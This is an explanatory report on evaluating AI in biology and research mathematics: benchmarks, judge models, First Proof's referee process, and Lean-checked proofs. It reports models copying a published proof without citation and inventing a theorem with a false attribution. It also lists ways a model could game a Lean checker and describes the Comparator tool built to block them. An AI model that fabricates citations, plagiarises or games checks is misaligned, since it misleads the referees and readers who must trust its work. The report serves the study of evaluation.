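| World Class Bio | Very rare specialist knowledge, 96 questions | 53.2% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 (each refused about 16%) |

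The higher scores in the last column are hard to interpret. A model that refuses over 90% of a test is scored on less than a tenth of the questions, and those are probably not typical, since models tend to refuse the questions that look most dangerous.

Developers also run SecureBio's tests themselves. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), written by Beam's developer, reports that the model scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. SecureBio says a score of 31% exceeds the median expert's. The report ranks Beam first of 13 models, but SecureBio had measured 64.7% for GPT-5.5 seven months earlier, so the ranking depends on which models the developer included and how it ran them. On the virology test, Beam answered only the questions without images, so its score is not comparable with results on the full test. SecureBio now runs models from nine companies with identical settings and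 posts their scores on a public dashboard.

FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, from 2024, covers a wider range of everyday biology research, such as finding information in papers, reading figures, correcting laboratory protocols and handling DNA sequences. Its questions were multiple-choice, and models have since come close to the maximum or passed human scores on several parts. Its successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), has more than 1,900 tasks, most of which require the model to produce an answer rather than choose one. Biologists who had or were working towards a doctorate wrote most of the questions about papers, and each question went through several rounds of review.

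For 125 protocol questions in the new test, an expert takes a working protocol and changes one step, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. The question describes the failure, and the model must identify the single error that would cause it. The expert knows the reference answer because they introduced the error. But Laurent and colleagues do not mention running the altered protocols, so the answer still depends on the expert's prediction of how the experiment would fail.

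Many DNA design tasks have a large number of valid solutions, so a program simulates the reaction to check whether the model's design works, rather than comparing it with a reference answer. Another 150 questions ask why a panel of experts excluded a particular study from a review of medical evidence. These measure agreement with the panel, much as the virology test does.

The models that Laurent and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had accuracies 26% to 46% lower on the new test than on the older LAB-Bench. The questions about figures and tables help explain the drop. Each comes in three versions. The model receives the image in one and the whole paper in another, and in the hardest it has to find the paper itself. Models read the images well but did much worse when they had to locate them. The study compares models' scores with one another and with scores on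 LAB-Bench, so it doesn't show how a working biologist would do.

### Marking research answers with a rubric

Scientific work often ends in an explanation rather than a short answer. To grade explanations, a test builder can write a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain and assigns points to each item. FrontierScience has 100 public short-answer questions by former science olympiad medallists and coaches, and 60 public research questions by 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors. Each research question should take an expert at least three to five hours, and two or more other experts reviewed each one. OpenAI keeps the remaining questions private to detect contamination.

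OpenAI discarded or changed questions that its own models answered well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably biases the benchmark against those models. Selecting questions this way also risks keeping those with a faulty reference answer or rubric, as described above.

Every research rubric adds up to 10 points, and an answer needs 7 to count as a success. One sample question is about phthalocyanines, a family of ring-shaped dye molecules in which nitrogen atoms bridge the segments of the ring. The model must explain how changing those nitrogens affects the molecule's electronic structure, spectra and reactivity, and how chemists can make the altered versions.

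An answer earns one point for explaining that the traditional synthesis forms all the nitrogen bridges in a single step, which gives chemists little control over them. An answer that mentions limitations without this detail gets half a point. Wang and colleagues print part of a sample response that should earn the full point, because it explains that the traditional method forms the ring in one step and limits how the bridging nitrogens can be changed.

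The response is weaker on magnetic resonance, a technique that shows how electrons move around the ring. For full credit, an answer must describe the signals from a version with 16 shared electrons, explain that they indicate an unstable, "antiaromatic" ring, and contrast them with the broad signals from a 17-electron version. The response contains only the general statement that antiaromatic segments can produce unusual patterns. This might earn half a point, or nothing from a stricter marker. The response is just as general about light absorption and reactivity. Even with half marks on the other nine points, it would score 5.5 and fail.

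This rubric can distinguish a precise answer from a fluent overview, but it can also penalise a good answer. Full credit for reactivity requires specific reactions with hydroxide and hydrazine, but the question mentions neither substance. A chemist who gave a correct account with different examples would lose at least half a point. The rubric measures how closely an answer matches the one its author had in mind, which depends only partly on scientific quality.

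OpenAI uses GPT-5 to mark the answers because expert markers would be too slow and expensive. GPT-5 receives the question, the rubric and the answer, goes through the rubric items and returns a total score. OpenAI instructs it to follow the rubric even if the rubric seems wrong. This makes the marking more consistent but prevents GPT-5 from correcting a faulty rubric.

Question writers had to ensure that marks from humans and from the judge model differed by no more than half a point overall. Wang and colleagues report no meaningful difference between the two, but they don't give a statistic for agreement. A half-point difference can turn a pass at 7 into a fail at 6.5. The judge also comes from the same company as some of the models it marks. Checking whether it favours them would require comparing its marks with human marks separately for each developer's models.

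*ScienceArena* (2026), a benchmark built from recent science olympiads, includes a more explicit check of its judge model. Two olympiad medallists in each subject marked AI models' answers together and agreed on a score for every rubric item. The builders then compared the judge model's scores with the medallists' scores.

Simple agreement can be misleading in such a comparison. If only a quarter of the answers deserve a pass, a judge that fails everything agrees with the experts 75% of the time. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

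κ = ( *a* − *c* ) / ( 1 − *c* ),

where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that fails everything gets a kappa of 0. If a judge and the experts each pass a quarter of the answers, they would agree by chance 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5%, of the time. Observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of about 0.73, where 1 would be perfect.

Wang and colleagues reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 had the highest scores, with 77% on the short-answer questions and 25% on the research questions. With 60 research questions, the usual margin of error on 25% is about 11 points. OpenAI averaged 30 attempts at each question, which reduces the variation between runs but not the uncertainty from having so few questions. The benchmark has no human baseline, so nobody knows whether a scientist from a neighbouring field would score above 25%, or how often two specialists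 would pass each other's answers.

Newer tests move further from short answers. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) gives AI agents whole research projects and grades them with both task-specific rubrics and general ones that cover invented results and reward hacking. *K-Bench* (2026) takes its tasks from scientists' real requests and describes a related test whose builders recovered questions from scientists' edits to published protocols. It notes that both tests give up "a clean reference key for fidelity to real scientific work". Scores depend more on the people or models that mark them as tasks become more like research.

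### Trials in the laboratory

Good advice may not help someone who lacks the skill to follow it, and only a trial with people at a laboratory bench can measure whether it does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half had access to large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, and the others had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the laboratory held 39 four-hour sessions in which participants attempted five tasks that together represent a common virology workflow.

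The organisers registered the trial before participants began, and the analysis plan before finding out which results belonged to which group. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. It had a representative on the trial's advisory board and advised on the design, but had no authority over it.

Across the five tasks, the group with language models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed as the internet group. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect. The trial did not show that the models helped, but it could easily have missed a real benefit. If 30% of the internet group and 42% of the language-model group could complete a task, the true ratio would be 1.4. With about 76 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 8 points, and a trial of this size would fail to detect the difference about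 two times in three.

Novices gained much more on written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people without a science background on written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with some scientific training and programming experience on longer computer tasks. The tests included the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Participants with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. However, the models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

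Although the ratios are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different tasks and measures of success, the difference between them fits what SecureBio wrote about unwritten knowledge. A novice can copy a model's answer on a written test, but in a laboratory the novice also has to describe what went wrong, recognise bad advice and carry out the next step by hand.

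## Expert referees for AI-written proofs

A program can grade FrontierMath because it only has to compare each answer with a reference answer. A proof problem usually states the conclusion in the question, so a response's conclusion doesn't show whether its argument is sound. A reference proof helps only partly, because a correct proof may use an approach that the problem's author never considered. An expert therefore has to read the whole argument and judge whether each step follows, unless the model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, which a computer can check.

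### Why AI-written proofs are tiring to check

Readers of a proof expect the most detail at the hardest steps. AI models often do the reverse, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues' report on the second round of tests by the mathematicians' project First Proof. The models worked through routine parts meticulously, and one system explained that (*d* − 1) − *b* equals *d* − *b* − 1. At the crucial step, a model might write only that the claim followed from "standard arguments", or cite a paper that did not contain it. Some correct proofs were so clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them, according to Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*.

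The mathematician Daniel Litt describes two other habits in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Models cite a real result as if it were stronger than it is, or they bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, one of First Proof's organisers, adds that some of these mistakes are ones no human who knew what all the words meant would make. A referee's experience of where people go wrong therefore helps less than usual.

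An error can be as small as one missing word. One problem asked whether a randomly fluctuating system has at most one invariant measure, a statistical equilibrium that stays the same over time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a published result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on a set of states to which the known equilibrium gives zero probability. A second equilibrium could lie entirely among those exceptions, so the proof had not ruled one out, which was the whole task. Three referees rejected the proof, and the organisers noted that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the mistake.

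### Who marked the Olympiad answers

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, sets six proof problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of them and scored 35 out of 42. According to Google DeepMind (2025), IMO coordinators graded and certified its model's answers by the same criteria as the students' solutions. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had not entered the competition, tested its model itself. According to Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores*, OpenAI applied the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet, and former medallists graded the answers.

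The choice of grader mattered because the cutoff for a gold medal that year was also 35 points. If a stricter marker had taken one point off any of the five solutions, the result would have been silver. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's graders were wrong, but the IMO had not appointed them, and OpenAI had an interest in the result. Google DeepMind had the same interest but left the marking to people who also had to mark hundreds of students fairly.

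The two companies also disagreed about when to publish. GDN Online reported that the IMO had asked the developers that worked with it to wait until 28 July. OpenAI announced its uncertified result on Saturday 19 July and said that an IMO board member had allowed this after the closing ceremony. Google DeepMind waited to announce its certified result until Monday 21 July, when the IMO let its partners publish early.

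A year later two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), announced perfect scores, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports RedNote's statement that it received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, that the rules strictly forbade human intervention, and that the IMO's organisers graded its answers. Only seven of the 666 students had full marks. Deedy Das, an investor, then reported that four other models he gave the problems to also scored a perfect 42. His test was unofficial, but if it is even roughly right, the Olympiad can no longer distinguish between the best models.

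### The first batch: nobody in charge of grading

First Proof takes its problems from research. On 5 February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten lemmas, which are smaller theorems that lead up to a larger result. They had proved each one in at most five pages but kept the proofs private. Anyone then had a week to try the problems with any AI system. The organisers did not check how people used the systems and did not grade the answers, so the verdicts came from discussion on a message board.

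OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. On 14 February its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of them (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). The organisers released their own proofs the same day, with comments on the best answers they had obtained from public models. *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) says the comments are meant to help experts assess such answers. On 20 February OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that at least five of its proofs had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had at first thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but the organisers' commentary and further analysis by outsiders persuaded it that the proof was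 wrong.

The episode shows that a developer's confidence in a proof is weak evidence until specialists have read it, even when the developer employs mathematicians and reports in good faith. OpenAI also openly disclosed that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after expert feedback, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. The model was still in training and improved during the week. It solved problems 9 and 10 first, then problem 6, and problem 4 two days after that. The five proofs therefore came from several versions of the model, with some human guidance, so nobody can use them to score a particular system.

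Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a system designed for mathematics, seemed to solve six problems, although experts disagreed about one of the proofs. Scientific American counted up to eight problems that OpenAI and Google together solved at least partly. Public models did much worse. In the organisers' own tests, they correctly proved two problems, and a nearly identical proof of one already existed. Outside groups that linked several public models together solved one more. The organisers had no control over the runs, so they could not tell whether the companies' advantage came from better models, better harnesses or more human help than was disclosed.

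### The second batch: thirty referees and four grades

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves and tested only public models and harnesses that call them. Mathematicians contributed problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Each also wrote a statement in advance about how new the argument was and how hard the problem had been. Another specialist checked each human reference proof before the test.

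Four systems took part. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered each problem from a single prompt. The other three were harnesses from teams at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), at Princeton, and at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. Each system had 24 hours for the ten problems, with no human help, and could write up to 12 pages per proof. The Zurich and Aarhus harness, ProofCouncil, returned nothing for problem 6, which left 39 solutions to grade.

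The problem authors suggested referees, and the organisers confirmed three for each problem. They replaced the systems' names with random animal names and gave each solution to two or three of the referees, who met at Harvard for two days. The referees could ask one another for mathematical clarification but had to reach their own judgments. An editorial board then combined their reports into one of four grades:

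- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreements are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** the proof has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but carrying it out requires significant further work.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two grades counted as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions decided the score. When some referees asked where that line was, the organisers told them to imagine a mathematician in the field repairing any mathematical error or gap in the solution. If the referee was confident enough in the repair that nobody would need to review it, the solution needed minor revisions, and otherwise it needed major ones. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

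The table counts the editorial decisions published by Abouzaid and colleagues.

| System | Main base model | Flawless | Minor | Major | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | – | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 (estimate) |

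Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. The UCLA harness cost about 41 times as much as ChatGPT alone and passed on the same five problems. ProofCouncil, by contrast, solved two problems that no other system solved. All three referees rated its proof for one of these, the equilibria problem that ChatGPT had failed, as essentially flawless. The proof was new and established a stronger intermediate result than the human proof did. Momus's score is poor evidence about Gemini, because the Princeton team reported signs that a technical fault had corrupted at least four of its calls.

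The time people had needed was a poor guide to what the systems could do. Two mathematicians had worked seriously on problem 6 for four to five months, but two systems produced essentially flawless proofs of it. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which had taken its author about two weeks at a third of his working time. Lauren Williams of Harvard, another organiser, suggested to Castelvecchi (2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*) that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the published literature.

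### Six or seven?

Accounts of ProofCouncil's score on the second batch differ. Castelvecchi gives six, as do the system's builders, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gives "six or seven", explaining that some answers fell close to the pass line. In October, First Proof announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems in the third batch, two more than in the second, which implies a second-batch score of seven.

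The published decisions point to problem 6 as a simpler explanation than the pass line. None of ProofCouncil's three failed solutions came close to a pass. The referees rejected one, debated whether another deserved rejection or major revisions, and recommended major revisions for the last. On problem 6, errors at OpenAI's end outlasted the harness's time limit. ChatGPT's answer to that problem came from a separate retry and was essentially flawless. ProofCouncil used the same base model and did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem, so Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that it would have earned the same grade on problem 6.

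Referees therefore passed six proofs, and the figure of seven probably includes one that ProofCouncil never delivered. Problem 6 would also explain Howlett's score of "four to five" for ChatGPT, which is five with the retry and four without it.

### Copied work and an invented theorem

Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University and is a variant of an old question about paper Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. The old question is how short the strip can be if it is 1 unit wide. Schwartz proved, in a paper published in 2025, that it must be longer than √3. At exactly √3 the strip folds flat into an equilateral triangle three layers thick, and any longer strip can form a Möbius band.

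For First Proof, Schwartz replaced smooth paper with surfaces made of flat triangles, whose edges must stretch or shrink according to certain rules. The earlier theorem does not apply to these surfaces, so a system had to find a new proof, or recognise that the old one was relevant and translate all of it for these surfaces. Schwartz wrote in advance that a good graduate student who knew the old proof could do this fairly quickly, while someone who did not might need years.

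Three systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places and reused its terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and its labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA harness used the same labels and cited two older authors but not Schwartz. ChatGPT cited the paper only as background to the other half of its solution. Momus failed because it applied the earlier theorem directly to surfaces that the theorem does not cover.

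The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution immediately if a person had submitted it. All three solutions still passed with minor revisions, because the mathematics was correct and the rule did not allow citation problems to lower a correct proof's grade any further. Only a reader who knew the paper could have told that the solutions copied from it. Because of the copying, the three passes are good evidence that the models can find and adapt a relevant proof, but much weaker evidence that they could have found the central idea themselves.

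Problem 4, by Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concerns two four-dimensional boxes and a map that covers the second with the first without increasing the area of any surface. The task was to prove that if the first box's shortest side is much shorter than the second's, the first box must still be large in one of two specified senses. ChatGPT presented a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, but that paper contains no such statement. The rest of the proof followed trivially and was formally correct, so a referee who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong. All three referees noticed that the theorem was invented.

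On the same problem, Momus made an error that referees could catch without knowing the literature. The first page of its proof stated two inequalities between the boxes' dimensions. If both boxes grow by a factor *c*, the left side of each inequality grows by *c*⁴ and the right side by *c*⁵. The right side is therefore greater for large *c* and the left side for small *c*, so neither inequality can hold for boxes of every size. Referees can reject a proof like this in minutes, whereas checking the invented theorem means consulting another paper.

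### The third batch: marks below zero

In October 2026 the organisers changed the scoring so that thirty referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Uncredited copying could therefore lower a solution's attribution score without affecting its correctness score. Scores ran from −1 to 1, as *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains. Wrong proofs could receive negative correctness scores, while blank answers and openly partial results received zero. A solution counted as correct if its average was at least 0.5, which allowed for small, easily corrected errors.

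First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports results for five systems. A new version of ProofCouncil, built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems, and Astra on its own solved seven. MerLean, an academic harness that also used Astra, solved four. Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, solved three. Humanize, which ran on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none. Every problem had at least one correct solution.

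Negative marks give a system a reason to stay silent when it is unsure. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the system's chance of being right is *p*, the expected mark for submitting is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

This is above zero only if *p* is more than one half. Siege declined to answer five problems, and three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. Leaving a problem blank saves referees' time, but the headline count does not reward it, because a blank and a wrong proof both count as failures. Average marks and the share of submitted proofs that were correct are better guides to how far to trust a system's proofs.

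The solutions were still weak in writing and citation. Referees judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition, though four received full marks.

Humanize scored zero because every one of its solutions contained major errors. Its run cost about $2,000 in total, and reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Yet Kimi K3 was one of the four models that, by Das's account, had scored full marks on the Olympiad in July. First Proof concluded that downloadable models lag further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured across general tests in May. The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because different teams built the harnesses and Humanize, unlike Astra, ProofCouncil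 and MerLean, could not search the web.

### How much ten problems can show

Seven correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%, by the Wilson interval. Comparing systems on the same problems helps only a little when their scores differ by two. Even if ProofCouncil solved all seven problems that Astra solved and two more, two equally good systems that differed on two problems would have both differences favour the same system half the time. Humanize's score of zero is more informative because it is hard to reconcile with a success rate above about 28%, which is well below any rate compatible with ProofCouncil's score.

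Comparing one batch with the next is harder still. First Proof reported that frontier systems had improved because Astra and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems than their predecessors. But the problems were new, the limit on the human proofs had risen from eight pages to twelve, and the scoring had changed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, advises against pooling the two batches for similar reasons. These scores alone would not establish that the systems improved, though they probably did, given what Astra achieved elsewhere.

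The problems are not a random sample of research mathematics either. Gilbert recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that contributors to the second batch prepared about 20 problems and tried them on public models, under an arrangement that prevented the models' providers from retaining them. The organisers dropped two after a model or its literature search found a quick route from published work, and none of the models tried had solved any of the ten problems they finally chose. This selection makes the problems harder than a typical lemma. As with Humanity's Last Exam, it also tends to keep faulty problems, though reviewing the human proofs in advance gives some protection.

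### Referees and the pass line

Problem authors are well placed to suggest referees because they know the few people who can judge a proof in a narrow specialty. But they may suggest people who think as they do, or grade the proofs themselves. One reviewer of problem 2, whose identity the report says readers can deduce, called it "pretty shocking" that the UCLA harness had cited other papers but not "mine". The reviewer therefore appears to be Schwartz, who set the problem. A problem's author may notice copying that others would miss, but may also judge a rival approach too harshly.

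The anonymous labels prevent a referee from favouring one company's model, but not from favouring the author's own method. The results show little sign of such a preference. Referees passed all three copied solutions to problem 2, and they praised ProofCouncil's new approach to the problem about equilibria. First Proof also publishes the solutions and the referees' reports, so other specialists can contest a grade.

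Referees agreed well on the most important question, whether a solution should pass. The editors' summaries for the second batch mention no solution that one referee would have passed and another failed. Some of this agreement may come from the meeting, where referees of the same problem could talk to one another.

Problem 3 shows how much judgment a pass can involve even when the referees agree. The task was to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality about random sums always holds. The full answer is unknown. The human authors had proved the inequality for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by linking it to a well-known conjecture. ProofCouncil missed the link and did not obtain that result. It proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k* for every positive integer *k*, and for *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All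 three referees called the mathematics correct and new, and recommended minor revisions. That is a reasonable verdict on research, but a grader who insisted on the authors' result would have failed the answer, and ProofCouncil's score would have been five.

### The cost in expert time

In the second batch, thirty people spent two days on 39 proofs, about a day and a half of expert time per proof. First Proof gave them modest research funding, and Williams told Howlett that the work was "kind of a painful, thankless task". The meeting was still fast for mathematics, where a journal review usually takes half a year or more.

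Models produce proofs much faster than experts can check them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written work on 372 open problems, and within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). At First Proof's rate, checking one proof for each problem would take about 570 days of expert time. That estimate is probably too low, because First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages and each referee could compare several answers to the same question.

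A model could read the proofs first and pass on only the plausible ones. Suppose that a share *p* of the proofs are valid, that the model rejects a share *r* of the invalid ones, and that it wrongly rejects a share *m* of the valid ones. For each valid proof that survives, experts then have to read on average

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / ( *p*(1 − *m*) )

proofs. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, who give this formula, tested such filters on First Proof solutions. They deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the judge to solve. When the filter could lose at most 5% of the valid proofs, a vote among repeated judgments by one model rejected 36% of the invalid ones. Their own method has one step propose specific errors and another check each of them, and after extra training it rejected 62%.

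In the second batch, 17 of the 39 proofs were valid. At that rate, the better filter would reduce the number of proofs experts read for each valid one from 2.3 to about 1.5. If only 5% were valid, the number would fall from 20 to between eight and nine. The experts would save a lot of work, but they would still receive more than a third of the invalid proofs.

Stronger models make similar mistakes. Inside ProofCouncil, a separate copy of GPT-5.5 Pro checked each draft. Schmitt and colleagues report that in the second batch, the checker accepted the incorrect proof of problem 8 and rejected the proof of problem 3 at every stage, although the referees passed that proof.

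## Unsolved problems and computer-checked proofs

FrontierMath's Tiers 1–4 and First Proof use problems that somebody has already solved, so a solution could in principle reach a model before the test. Unsolved problems avoid this risk, but they have no reference answer, so graders need another way to tell whether a model has solved them.

A problem can also seem unsolved because nobody has searched the literature well enough. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that AI had solved ten of Paul Erdős's problems. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that the literature already contained the solutions, but the problems were so obscure that few people had noticed. This is less likely with famous problems, because many specialists would know if somebody had solved one.

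### Solutions that a program can check

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems began as a pilot in January 2026 and grew to 50 problems on 31 July, according to *SqueezeBench* (2026). Working mathematicians supply the problems. Each solution has to be an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a program to check.

A question from Erdős and Selfridge, though not taken from that benchmark, shows what this kind of test can and cannot grade. A covering system is a finite list of arithmetic progressions, each with a different step, that together contain every whole number. One example combines the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, and the numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, of 5 when divided by 6, and of 7 when divided by 12. The pattern repeats every twelve numbers, so a program has to check only twelve. Erdős and Selfridge asked whether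 all the steps could be odd numbers greater than 1. A program could confirm such a list if somebody found one. But if none exists, a test that accepts only objects cannot give credit for proving that.

Adamczewski and Bloom cite Epoch's estimate that 10–40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems have no solution of the required kind, so a perfect system might score anywhere from 60% to 90%. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their checking programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. Most research mathematics does not fit the format, because its problems call for proofs of general statements.

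### How Lean settles correctness

Lean can handle general statements, and it lets a model prove either a conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. The model writes its proof in Lean's formal language, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. In First Proof's second batch, ChatGPT overlooked the words "almost everywhere" in a published theorem, and expert referees had to find the mistake. In Lean, the theorem would not have applied and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

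A model that earns credit by passing a check may try to pass it without proving the conjecture. In Lean, a submission could leave a gap in the proof using a placeholder named "sorry", redefine a word in the conjecture so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, add the conjecture as an axiom, or switch off the kernel. Epoch AI therefore uses Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator runs in a separate environment that the model cannot alter. It requires the statement and every definition it depends on to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. A bug in Lean could still let a false proof through, but Epoch expects this to be extremely rare and fairly easy to recognise.

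### What the formal statement leaves to experts

Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement as written. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, a person has to judge whether that statement correctly translates the original conjecture. The post discusses ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026. Checking the translations meant reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages of mathematics, but the reader has to know both Lean and the subject, and has to check the definitions that the statements use.

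A translation can contain errors that are hard to see. The problem collection *OpenFrontiers* (2026) left out Vaught's conjecture, which concerns how many different countable models a logical theory can have. The available formal version followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis, which holds that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that hypothesis, so nobody could have disproved the formal version, even if the conjecture logicians have in mind is false.

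The original question can also be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier study in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent settled nine statements from seven problems, but unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. One of the other three used the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, and the conjecture is still open under a third. Lean had accepted the proofs, but it remained unclear which meaning Erdős had intended.

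### FrontierMath Erdős

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. In August 2026 it listed 652 as open. Bloom had previously criticised the use of this list to measure AI progress, because many of the problems AI had solved were forgotten ones that could be solved with well-known techniques. For FrontierMath Erdős, he picked the 68 that seemed most difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. By Bloom's rough estimate, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard before then.

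The selection reflects one mathematician's taste. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), so a single new idea might settle several of them. The 68 entries cover only 65 numbered problems. One problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility has its own entry, so proving any one of them would settle all three.

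Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library already contained Lean statements for 50 of the entries. Epoch had AI write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one against the original problem. At the launch on 1 September, Epoch said that its staff were not Lean experts and that it was seeking further expert review, so the 18 may still contain errors.

Each model got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access, but they could use Python, a computer algebra system and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and its successor, 5.1), solved none. The Wilson interval is about 1% to 10% for Astra's score and 0% to 5% for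 each of the others, so the scores alone do not firmly establish that Astra is better.

OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's harness calculated the model's costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and counted only solutions that had cost at most $300, which excluded a third solution that had cost $405. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because a model paces its work by the budget it is shown, and Astra's budget tool still showed about $140 left when the real $300 had run out.

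### Five solutions and a score of two

Epoch made many further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across these attempts and the benchmark run, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once.

| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Must the largest of *n* whole numbers be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if all their subsets have different sums? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
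| 74 | Can a network that is extremely close to two-colourable still need infinitely many colours? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Does the number of primes dividing the sums of pairs from *n* numbers always grow faster than log *n*? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Must a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can the most links a network may have while avoiding a fixed pattern grow at every fractional power from 1 up to 2? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

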